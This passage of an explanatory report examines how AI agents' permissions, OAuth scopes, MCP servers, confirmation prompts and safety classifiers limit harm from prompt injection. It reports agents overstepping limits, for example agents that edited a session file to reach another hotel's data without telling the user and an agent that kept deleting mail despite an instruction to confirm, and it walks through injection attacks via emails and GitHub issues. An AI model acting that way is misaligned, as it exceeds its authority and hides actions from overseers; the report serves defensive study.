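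No rating in a CVSS base score measures a program's own permissions. They affect the score only through the harm an attack could do with them. The "privileges required" rating covers only the privileges an attacker must have before the attack.

If a researcher assumes that some injection will eventually work, which is fair for most models, the resulting score would rate that assumed attack. A vendor could then ask to see the attack.

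Scoring the same attack with and without the excess permission is the closest available way to show how much the permission adds to the severity. The mail assistant gets 9.1 with the wide token and 5.3 with the narrow one. Removing only the power to delete would lower the score to 8.2, if the scorer considers a few forged messages a low loss of integrity. CVSS scores aren't designed to be subtracted, so the 3.8-point difference isn't a real measurement. But the two scores give a researcher a concrete way to include the permission in the report while demonstrating only one working attack.

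## Scoped tokens, narrower tools and checks outside the model

The developer can limit the mail assistant's powers in the tool, the token or the code that executes each call, without changing the model. If the assistant only summarises mail, any one of these limits can stop the theft. The limits get harder to set as the assistant's job grows, and an assistant that has to answer strangers needs protection beyond them.

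### Narrower tools

An email summariser needs only a tool that fetches messages. If the model writes a "send mail" call anyway, the host returns an error because it has no tool by that name.

An assistant that answers mail has to send replies, but the model doesn't have to choose the recipient. The developer can build a reply tool that accepts only text and have the host application copy the address from the incoming message. The model then can't send the owner's contracts to an arbitrary address. But if an attacker wrote the incoming message, the model can still paste a contract into the reply.

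Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this kind of cut on software for managing hotels. The software keeps many hotels' records in one database, and one manager may have access to several hotels. Usually the model puts a hotel's number in its call, and the server checks that the manager may see that hotel. Someone who steers the model can then reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t) for all t ∈ E(p),

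where p is the manager, E(p) is the set of hotels the manager may see, and Rows(t) is the records of hotel t. One successful injection therefore exposes every hotel in the manager's account, even if the manager was working on only one.

In the experiment, the manager had access to three hotels and was working on one. Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials across eight model configurations, using three versions of the tool. The first took a hotel number as an argument and checked it correctly. The second had no hotel argument and took the hotel from the session. The third kept the argument, and the model was given a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

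In some trials, the user asked for a second hotel's figures for a "cross-property comparison". When the tool took the hotel number as an argument, the models tried to fetch the figures in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied them every time. When the argument was removed, the models didn't get the data through the tool in any of 56 trials. The standing instruction also prevented every leak in 33 trials, but that result depends on how those particular models behave, while removing the argument works whichever model writes the call.

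In 12 of the 56 trials, the agent still got the other hotel's data. The test system kept the session's hotel in an ordinary file, and some agents with a command line edited or replaced the file. None of them told the user. Removing an argument is not enough if the agent can change the source of its value. The real deployment takes the value from a signed token, and the server refused every altered or unsigned token that Baig and colleagues tried.

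The 26 "leaks" are debatable, because the user who made the request was entitled to see all three hotels, and a real manager might well want to compare them. Removing the hotel number prevents that comparison, at least until the manager switches hotels. Baig and colleagues measured database delays but not how many legitimate tasks failed. Their guarantee for the real deployment is also looser than the experiment suggests, because it only restricts an agent to the hotels that the manager's token covers, which may be many more than the one the manager is working on.

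### One request through OAuth

A narrow tool limits only the calls that go through it, whereas a service enforces a token's scopes however the request arrives. Suppose the owner connects the assistant to the mailbox through an MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) and the OAuth rules it builds on, a request to read mail runs like this:

1. The assistant sends the owner's browser to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for permission to read mail. The request names the MCP server that will receive the token.
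2. The owner signs in and approves. The authorization server returns a short code to an address that the assistant registered beforehand.
3. The assistant trades the code for a token, using a one-time secret to prove that it started the request.
4. The assistant sends the token with its call. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, covers reading and was meant for this server.
5. The MCP server fetches the messages from the mail service with a separate token. It must not pass on the one it received.

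The two tokens in this chain can have different scopes. If the assistant's token permits only reading but the MCP server's own token also permits sending, the read-only limit depends on the MCP server's code to enforce it. For the mail service itself to reject send requests, the developer has to narrow both tokens.

Longer chains can use token exchange, an OAuth extension that lets a program trade one token for another for use at the next service. The new token can carry fewer scopes and record both the person who started the task and the program acting for them. If the company's agent in the salary example trades the employee's token this way, the HR database can check the employee's rights and refuse the query.

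Token exchange doesn't ensure that the new token is narrower, though. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared nine identity and delegation standards and found that none covered everything a chain of agents needs. In their comparison, token exchange records who delegated to whom but only partly ensures that rights shrink at each step.

An on-behalf-of token doesn't help the mail assistant, which already acts with its owner's rights.

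The MCP specification also recommends short-lived tokens to limit the harm from a stolen one. But prompt injection doesn't require stealing a token. The attacker's email works as long as the assistant has a valid token when it reads the email, and an assistant in daily use always has one.

A token's expiry could be a good time to drop rights the agent no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping a credential narrow over its whole life. MCP does little to keep credentials narrow, because a client that needs a new scope also requests all its old ones again. An assistant that has summarised mail, answered a message and deleted newsletters ends up with a token for reading, sending and deleting, and it can still delete mail after the newsletters are gone unless someone removes that permission.

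### MCP's own confused deputy

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem that can occur without a language model. It involves a proxy, an MCP server that connects many assistants to one outside service, such as a file store. The proxy uses a single fixed client ID with the file store, which therefore can't distinguish the assistants behind it.

The owner approves the proxy once, while connecting a trusted assistant, and the file store saves that consent in a browser cookie. Later an attacker registers another program with the proxy and gets the owner to click a link. The file store finds the same client ID and the earlier consent, so it skips the consent screen. The attacker's program receives a token for the owner's files, although the owner never approved that program.

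The prescribed fix is for the proxy itself to request the user's consent for each program before sending the user to the file store. It must record which programs each user has approved. Its consent page must show the program's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the result, and the proxy must reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, deprecates the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed to the attack.

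This should work well because it identifies which program is asking, information the file store lacked. It doesn't help the mail assistant, whose owner approved the same program that later forwarded the mail. Dantuluri and Sundi rate the same version of MCP's rules as vulnerable to an agent misled by injected content. A vendor can therefore truthfully say it follows MCP's confused-deputy guidance and still have the flaw a researcher is reporting.

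Many MCP servers don't check tokens at all. In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote servers offered tools without any authentication.

### How MiniScope picks the narrowest scopes

Choosing the narrowest token by hand is tedious, because several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one possible scope. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the choice. Their system reads a service's public documentation to learn which scopes permit which operations. It then takes the agent's plan, which is a list of calls, and solves

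minimise Σ cost(s) · xₛ
so that every call in the plan has at least one chosen scope that permits it,

where xₛ is 1 if the system chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

Suppose a mail service has a reading scope that permits 30 operations, a sending scope that permits 1, and a combined scope that permits 50. To summarise mail, the assistant needs only the reading scope. To answer a message, it must both read and send, and MiniScope picks the two narrow scopes because together they permit 31 operations instead of 50.

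Under MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions. The system prompts the user to approve whatever the plan needs, checks every call against those approvals, and attaches the credentials itself so that the agent never has them. Permissions granted for one session expire when it ends. In tests, these steps made tasks take 1–6% longer. Zhu and colleagues also tried having a language model choose the scopes. Commercial models chose the best set 70–83% of the time, and open-source models did so 20–34% of the time.

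They then compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors request with those needed for the connectors' advertised functions. Six of the nine connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered to read mail, but it requested permissions for 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The comparison directly measures G ∖ N in widely used products, though the figures date from late 2025 and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

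Counting operations is a crude way to measure how much privilege a scope grants, because a scope that only deletes mailboxes counts as smaller than one with ten ways to read a calendar. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss the possibility of more than one minimal scope. If two scopes both permit a call and neither contains the other, a vendor and a researcher could each defend a different one as "least" privilege.

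Zhu and colleagues work through one example attack, but don't report how often MiniScope stops real ones. The owner asks the assistant to answer an email, which contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The model's new plan needs permission to delete, so MiniScope prompts the owner, who refuses. The email isn't deleted, but the task stops and the owner's reply is not sent.

If the same email had asked for private information in the reply, the plan would have needed only the permissions to read and send, which the task requires anyway. MiniScope would have had nothing unusual to show the owner. Zhu and colleagues say that its guarantees don't cover attacks that stay within the granted scopes.

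### A token for one repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test on GitHub, where developers keep code in repositories. The user had several private repositories and a public one where anyone could report a problem, and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports there. One report contained instructions for the model, and the agent copied details from the private repositories, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America, into a proposed change to the public one.

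According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent in the test could reach private information because GitHub's MCP server works on the user's account. The test didn't use a bug in the server. The task needed only the reports in one public repository, so access to private repositories was excess.

A token limited to the public repository would have kept the salary private. The model would have been just as easy to mislead and might have posted nonsense there, but it would have had no private data to publish. A read-only token for every repository would also have prevented this leak, but it is the weaker choice because the private data would still have reached the model and might have leaked some other way.

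Invariant Labs recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It suggests a rule, enforced outside the model, that allows one repository per session. Once the agent has opened a public repository, the rule blocks any call to a private one, even if the token would permit it. The company promotes its own product for enforcing such rules, but its objection to token permissions is reasonable, since a developer with thirty repositories is unlikely to manage thirty tokens. However, the rule also blocks legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one repository to another.

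In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan MCP tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scanning protects against some of the most damaging leaks, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary, which has no recognisable format.

### The role behind a code sandbox

Agents that run in the cloud often get their permissions from an execution role, a set of rights that the cloud provider turns into temporary credentials. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports two flaws that a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust found in an AWS software kit for building agents. The kit has a function that installs extra software in the sandbox where an agent runs code. A crafted input to that function could make the sandbox run an attacker's commands.

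The potential harm depended on what permissions the customer had given the sandbox. If it had an execution role, the attacker's commands could obtain the role's credentials and do whatever the role permitted. A role that could only read one storage folder would expose just that folder, while an administrator's role would give the attacker control of the account.

Both flaws received CVE identifiers and a CVSS version 3.1 score of 7.3. The score is the same for every customer, so it doesn't reflect the permissions of the role each customer attached. AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1 of the kit, and AWS (2026) advises anyone who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-written input to the function. Upgrading protects customers from these two flaws but doesn't narrow the permissions of their roles.

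Some people may not know how much access their agents have. AWS's starter toolkit creates an execution role automatically when it sets up an agent, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Permissions that sound harmless can also be very broad. AWS's ready-made "ReadOnlyAccess" policy permitted 3,061 actions at the end of October 2026, according to IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the policy. These actions include reading every object in every storage bucket and reading some stored passwords and keys.

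KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has since previewed separate identities for individual agents. That should make it easier to give each agent a narrow role, but somebody will still have to decide which permissions the role should include.

### Checks on each call

A policy check on each call, like Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, can limit arguments that the tool and the token don't. If the check let the mail assistant send only to people in the owner's address book, the assistant couldn't forward anything to an unknown attacker, but it also couldn't answer a new customer.

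Dantuluri and Sundi, like Mellafe Zuvic, found no such check by default in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two. MCP did somewhat better because its servers check tokens outside the model, but its rules don't narrow rights when one agent hands part of a task to another.

Their remedy is a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. It issues a new token whenever one agent delegates work to another. If Cₙ is the set of actions that the nth token in the chain permits, the broker ensures that

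Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ,

so rights can shrink along the chain but never grow. The broker also binds each token to the agent that received it, which makes a stolen token useless elsewhere. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent with a shared, broad token could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulation. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 mainly reflects how small the simulated tasks were, because the compromised agent could reach exactly the actions in its delegated task. The simulation also assumes that somebody has already worked out which actions each task needs, which is usually the hard part. The simulation didn't use a language model, and both researchers work for a company that sells a related product.

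Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks confused deputies, but it can block only misuse that falls outside the token's permissions. If the mail assistant's token permits reading and sending, the broker will let the assistant forward the owner's mail to an attacker.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. In the GitHub test, the owner might have wanted the agent to read a private repository on one day and write to a public one on another, but the leak came from doing both in the same session. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation, or what a series of permitted calls can do in combination, as one of the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorization. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session is a simple limit of this kind. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a more general one, a company policy that prohibits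 certain combinations of permissions.

### What narrow rights cost

Developers can request only the scopes a service offers, and these are often coarse. Zhu and colleagues counted 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 operations. Slack has 84 scopes for 247 operations, but its standard permission to send messages typically covers everyone in the workspace. A developer can set a tighter limit with a narrow tool or a check on arguments, but the service doesn't enforce that limit, so a mistake in the developer's code can undo it.

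Open-ended tasks are harder to scope because the rights they need change as the agent learns more. According to Noyan, companies typically avoid the problem by giving an agent fixed credentials that cover every task its role might involve. The agent then permanently holds excess permissions, which narrow tokens are supposed to prevent.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter approach for coding agents, called CapScope. It sets a ceiling on the agent's rights for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. An attacker's text therefore can't raise the ceiling, but neither can useful information the agent finds during the task. The agent looking into a slow website would have to stop if it found that a server needed restarting and the ceiling didn't allow that.

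The alternative is to let the agent ask for more rights as it works, as MiniScope does, but this requires the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

Researchers have more often measured how much these controls improve security than how many legitimate tasks they block. Baig and colleagues and Dantuluri and Sundi report delays, but not how much legitimate work their systems prevent. *SkillScope* (2026) reports both effects for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its constraints cut actions that went beyond the user's task by 88.56% while preserving the completion of legitimate tasks.

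*SkillScope* also gives one of the few counts of excess permission, with 6,590 confirmed over-privileged skills among 68,312, or about 10%. The share of agents with excess permission could be much higher, because an agent with no over-privileged skills may still have an administrator's token.

### An assistant that must read and send

Suppose the owner wants an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches old messages and writes replies. It has no excess permission, but the theft still works. To do its job, the assistant needs all three parts of what Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

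The developer can still change whose authority the assistant uses at each step. Normally it acts with the owner's rights even when a stranger's email prompted the action. Surapani and colleagues propose separately tracking who delegated authority to whom and where the text behind an action came from. A call should then run only if the owner's delegation covers it and the text that prompted it came from a source allowed to trigger it.

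A strict way to apply this is to limit the assistant to actions that everyone whose text it has read is allowed to cause. If W is the set of those people, including the owner, and A(w) is what person w may cause, the assistant may take only the actions in

⋂ A(w) for all w ∈ W.

The owner has to decide what strangers may cause. A sensible choice is that anyone may have their own message read and answered.

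| Action after reading a stranger's email | May the owner cause it? | May the stranger cause it? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the stranger's message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to that message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the owner's other mail | Yes | No | No |
| Forward an old contract to the stranger | Yes | No | No |

The theft now fails because a sender with no right to the owner's other mail can't make the assistant fetch that mail. This is the same fix as running the salary query with the employee's rights, applied here to the sender of the email. The host must also start each stranger's email in a fresh context, since a model that has already read the contract could repeat it in a reply without searching for it. It must also verify who wrote each message, or an attacker could forge a colleague's address and get the colleague's rights. Even then, a stranger may still get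 the assistant to write something foolish in the owner's name.

The rule has to count everything the model has read, because nobody can reliably tell which text caused an action. This blocks some ordinary work. If the owner writes "answer Anna's email and attach the contract", the assistant has to read Anna's email, and the rule then stops it from attaching the contract because Anna has no right of her own to it.

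CaMeL, one of the systems that Dantuluri and Sundi summarise, can avoid this problem by deriving a plan from the owner's request alone and holding the agent to it. The owner asked for the contract, so the plan includes attaching it, and Anna's email cannot add another step.

This kind of plan requires an owner who knows what should happen. With a request like "deal with my inbox", the incoming emails largely determine the tasks. The assistant can answer routine questions using only the rights of the people who asked them, but it has to ask the owner about anything that needs the owner's rights.

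## Confirmation prompts and what a person's approval protects

A confirmation prompt is a request for a person's approval before an agent carries out an action. It suits an assistant that needs to send mail, because a narrow token can't ensure that the assistant sends only appropriate messages. It works only if the person notices the one request they should refuse, and recent measurements suggest that people often don't.

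### From the model's call to the owner's click

With a prompt in place, the mail assistant's attempt to send a message goes like this:

1. The model writes a call to the sending tool, with a recipient and a text.
2. The host checks its rules, which tell it to run the call, refuse it or ask the owner.
3. If the rules tell it to ask, the host pauses and shows the owner a description of the call.
4. The owner approves or refuses.
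5. After an approval, the host attaches the token and executes the call. After a refusal, it tells the model, which may try something else.

Products differ in which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally needed approval to change files or run most commands, but not to read files, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Android Developers advises app makers to ask the user before a model deletes data, buys something, sends a message or changes a critical setting.

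The host's code has to enforce the pause for confirmation, because an instruction to the model is only text, which it may or may not follow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

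Users can't always tell when a product will ask for permission. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn off this behavior except by removing the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode asked every time, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

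### One call, a session or every later use

An approval can cover much more than the action on the screen.

| What the owner approves | What the owner has seen | What the assistant may then do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| This message | Its recipient and text | Nothing more |
| Sending, for this session | One message | Send anything to anyone until the session ends |
| Sending, always | One message | Send anything to anyone until the owner changes the setting |
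| The mail tool or its server | A name and a description | Whatever the host allows a trusted tool to do |

If an owner approves sending for the whole session when the agent is answering a colleague at nine o'clock, that approval also covers forwarding a contract to a stranger at eleven. The permission to send is then ambient authority again until the session ends.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. They warn that session approvals and "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's access, with no sound mechanism for narrowing it. Michael and Roesner found an example in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session started without access to the user's folders, but an old session kept the access the user had granted, and the app offered no way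 to withdraw it.

Trusting a folder, tool or server is a different decision from approving an action. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code shows the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" The project can contain settings that make the agent run commands, so the developer has to judge where the files came from before the agent has proposed any action.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had consented. In the most direct case, the code came from settings in the project folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program wait for the user's answer. Those reports were fairly easy to accept because the user had not yet agreed to anything. After a user clicks "trust", researchers and vendors can disagree about how much the click covers, as they did over a report called TrustFall.

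A decision to trust a tool can also go out of date. Anthropic points out that users can inspect a local tool and keep the same version, but whoever runs a remote tool can change what it does after users have approved it.

### Why the permission is still there

OWASP counts a missing approval step as excessive autonomy, even if the agent needs the permissions it uses, because no person has reviewed the action. Developers can put the step in the tool or in the service behind it. In OWASP's example, an app writes social media posts for a user, and the function that publishes them requires the user's approval. This is a good place for the check because every post published through that function has to pass it.

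Adding a confirmation prompt doesn't reduce the assistant's permissions. If its token permits reading, sending and deleting mail, it still permits all three. The mail service doesn't check for the person's approval and will accept a deletion from any program that presents the token. A careless click, an old session approval or a bug in the host is enough to let a deletion through.

If the assistant only summarises mail, a read-only token is better than a confirmation prompt, and the owner has nothing to approve. If a vendor responds to a report about the summariser by adding a prompt, that fixes the excessive autonomy but leaves the excess permission in place. If the assistant also answers mail, its token has to allow sending, but a prompt can still stop a bad message.

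### How often people approve

Inattention to prompts was a problem in browsers and phones long before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. Other studies found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. The way prompts were presented also changed how people responded, so the older research doesn't imply that every prompt is useless.

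Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These rates don't prove that users are careless. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but the comparison is weak because people can reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach.

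The same Anthropic article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 910 approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing confirmation prompts. Still, these caveats are unlikely to account for all the approvals.

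Yan's participants, who all worked outside the software industry, did much better. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group that had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those unrequested actions. The session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Unwanted actions were far more common than in ordinary use, which probably kept people alert. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. Of this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 35% let it read private messages.

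Yan asked another group to set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked about unwanted actions, they approved two thirds of them, so this group blocked only about 40% of all unwanted actions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

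Developers admit that they don't always review agents' requests closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. The share was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). In a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default.

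Some users turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. These users may still be watching the agent. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works.

### How many organisations require sign-off

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

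Sign-off is still common among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed. Of these, 63% require approval or a warning before risky actions, and 50% require an extra human review for high-risk changes. The two surveys are compatible because a company can drop approval for routine work and keep it for the rest.

An organisation that stops asking for approval before an agent acts can still check the agent's actions afterwards, if it has the records. In the survey Zorz reports, only 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Wu and colleagues' study, 20% of developers log or audit agent actions.

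### Sandboxes and classifiers in place of prompts

A sandbox confines an agent to certain folders and network addresses. The agent works freely inside these limits, and the host prompts the user only when the agent tries to cross them. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

Unlike a confirmation prompt, a sandbox reduces what the agent can do, but it can't stop misuse of something the agent is allowed to reach. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's service, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that connection to steal a user's files. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credential. The mail assistant has the same problem because it has to reach the mail service to do its job.

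The other substitute is a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely but sends riskier actions, such as most shell commands, to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the documents the agent has read, so an attacker's text in those documents can't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

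Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% (about nine) of only 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In the later experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

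In most of the early misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. A confirmation prompt would have let the user say whether they had. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

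Auto mode's record against prompt injection is harder to interpret, because the models resist nearly all attacks without it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. It has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

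### One harmful action among a hundred

Suppose an agent's work produces 100 prompts a day and one of them is for a harmful action. Let q be the chance that the harmful action triggers a prompt, and a the chance that the person refuses it when the prompt appears. Then

chance of catching it = q × a.

If the host asks about everything, q is 1. For a, take the testers' rates and suppose that attention is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest. If the harmful action is equally likely to come at any point in the day,

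a = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The person catches it on about one day in nine.

Now suppose the host prompts only for irreversible actions, and there are ten of those a day. It misses one harmful action in ten, which goes through without a prompt, so q is 0.9. The result depends mostly on how carefully the person reads the remaining prompts. The 60% in the table is roughly what Yan's participants achieved.

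| When the host asks | Prompts a day | q | a | Chance of catching the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, attention fading | 100 | 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Irreversible actions, attention as in a fresh session | 10 | 0.9 | 17% | 15% |
| Irreversible actions, close attention | 10 | 0.9 | 60% | 54% |
| Every action, close attention | 100 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

Reading every confirmation prompt closely gives the best result, but few people could keep it up. At 30 seconds each, 100 prompts a day take 50 minutes, while ten take five minutes.

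Showing people fewer prompts doesn't help much unless they read the remaining ones more carefully, and they may not. In Yan's study, a model approved some actions for one group and left the rest, including all seven unwanted ones, for the participants to decide. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, a slightly smaller share than participants who saw every prompt.

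Selective asking also depends on how well the rules sort actions. With attention at 17%, it catches more harmful actions than showing the owner all 100 prompts only if q, the share of harmful actions the rules flag, is above about 65%.

A classifier that blocks 89% of harmful actions beats every row in the table. Over 20 working days, it would miss about two of the 20 harmful actions, while a tired person would approve about 18. At the early version's error rate, it would also block about two harmless actions a week. Most people will face far fewer than one harmful action a day, though, and the rarer such actions are, the harder it is to stay alert for them.

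A common approach is to block some actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a scientific computing platform. Its agents can edit the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to an agent's own settings could loosen its permissions. By default, they also need approval to submit a computing job. The mail assistant can save a draft without asking, but it needs approval to send or permanently delete messages.

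### What informed approval requires

A person can't give informed approval without knowing what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. Approval can also fail when the text on the screen doesn't match the action that follows.

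If the mail assistant's prompt reads only "Allow send_email?", the owner has almost no information for judging the request. A useful prompt would show the full address and whether the owner has ever written to it, and list any attachments or passages from older mail. It would also show that the assistant had just read a message from a stranger. The host can get most of this from the call and its own records, without relying on the model's description of its action.

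The person also needs enough expertise to judge the request. Anthropic first relied on confirmation prompts in Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read commands. Anthropic decided that the office workers Claude Cowork is for shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so it gave that product a fixed boundary instead.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and let users refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. Having something concrete to check may also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

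Even an expert can't always predict a command's effects from its text, because the same command can do different things in different folders. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, has a model judge what it did, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the result. On 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode. A person deciding whether to approve a command could use the same kind of report on what it did. But the method only works for actions the sandbox can reverse, which excludes sending an email.

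### Whether prompts shift the blame to users

Critics argue that confirmation prompts protect the vendor more than the user, because the vendor can point to the user's click if something goes wrong. Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts can make users appear to be in control when they have little real say in how permissions work. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that its prompts required users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and placed "the review burden on users". A vendor that knows testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands has little reason to treat an approval as evidence that the user understood and accepted the risk.

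Users make some of these choices knowingly. In 80 of the incident reports about files, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some users had switched on a mode that allows everything. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. It seems fair to hold them partly responsible, along with the vendor, which designed both options.

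Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, whom Zorz quotes, holds whichever organisation switched the agent on responsible and says that "the vendor is never the answer". That rule may suit a company whose security team can set its own limits, but it's harsh on someone who installed a mail assistant at home and has only the confirmation prompts the vendor provided.

The best argument for keeping prompts is that only the user can answer some questions. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can supply information the user never gave it, and that an attacker might manipulate a model acting as judge. As further support, they note that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on an automated check of the user's intent. Anthropic's new default has weakened that evidence, but the point about missing information still holds, since only the owner knows, for example, whether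 Anna should get the contract.

An approval should count as consent only if the person had a realistic chance to judge the request. An owner who sees one prompt in a day, showing a new recipient and an attached contract, has that chance, but an owner facing the ninetieth unexplained command of the afternoon doesn't, even though the host records the same click for both.

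## Why vendors reject most reports of excess permission and accept some

Vendors usually respond to a report about an agent's permissions by asking whether the product did anything its user hadn't agreed to. In each of two pairs of cases, Anthropic answered yes in one case and no in the other, although the software had much the same power over the user's computer in both.

### Two reports on Claude's desktop extensions

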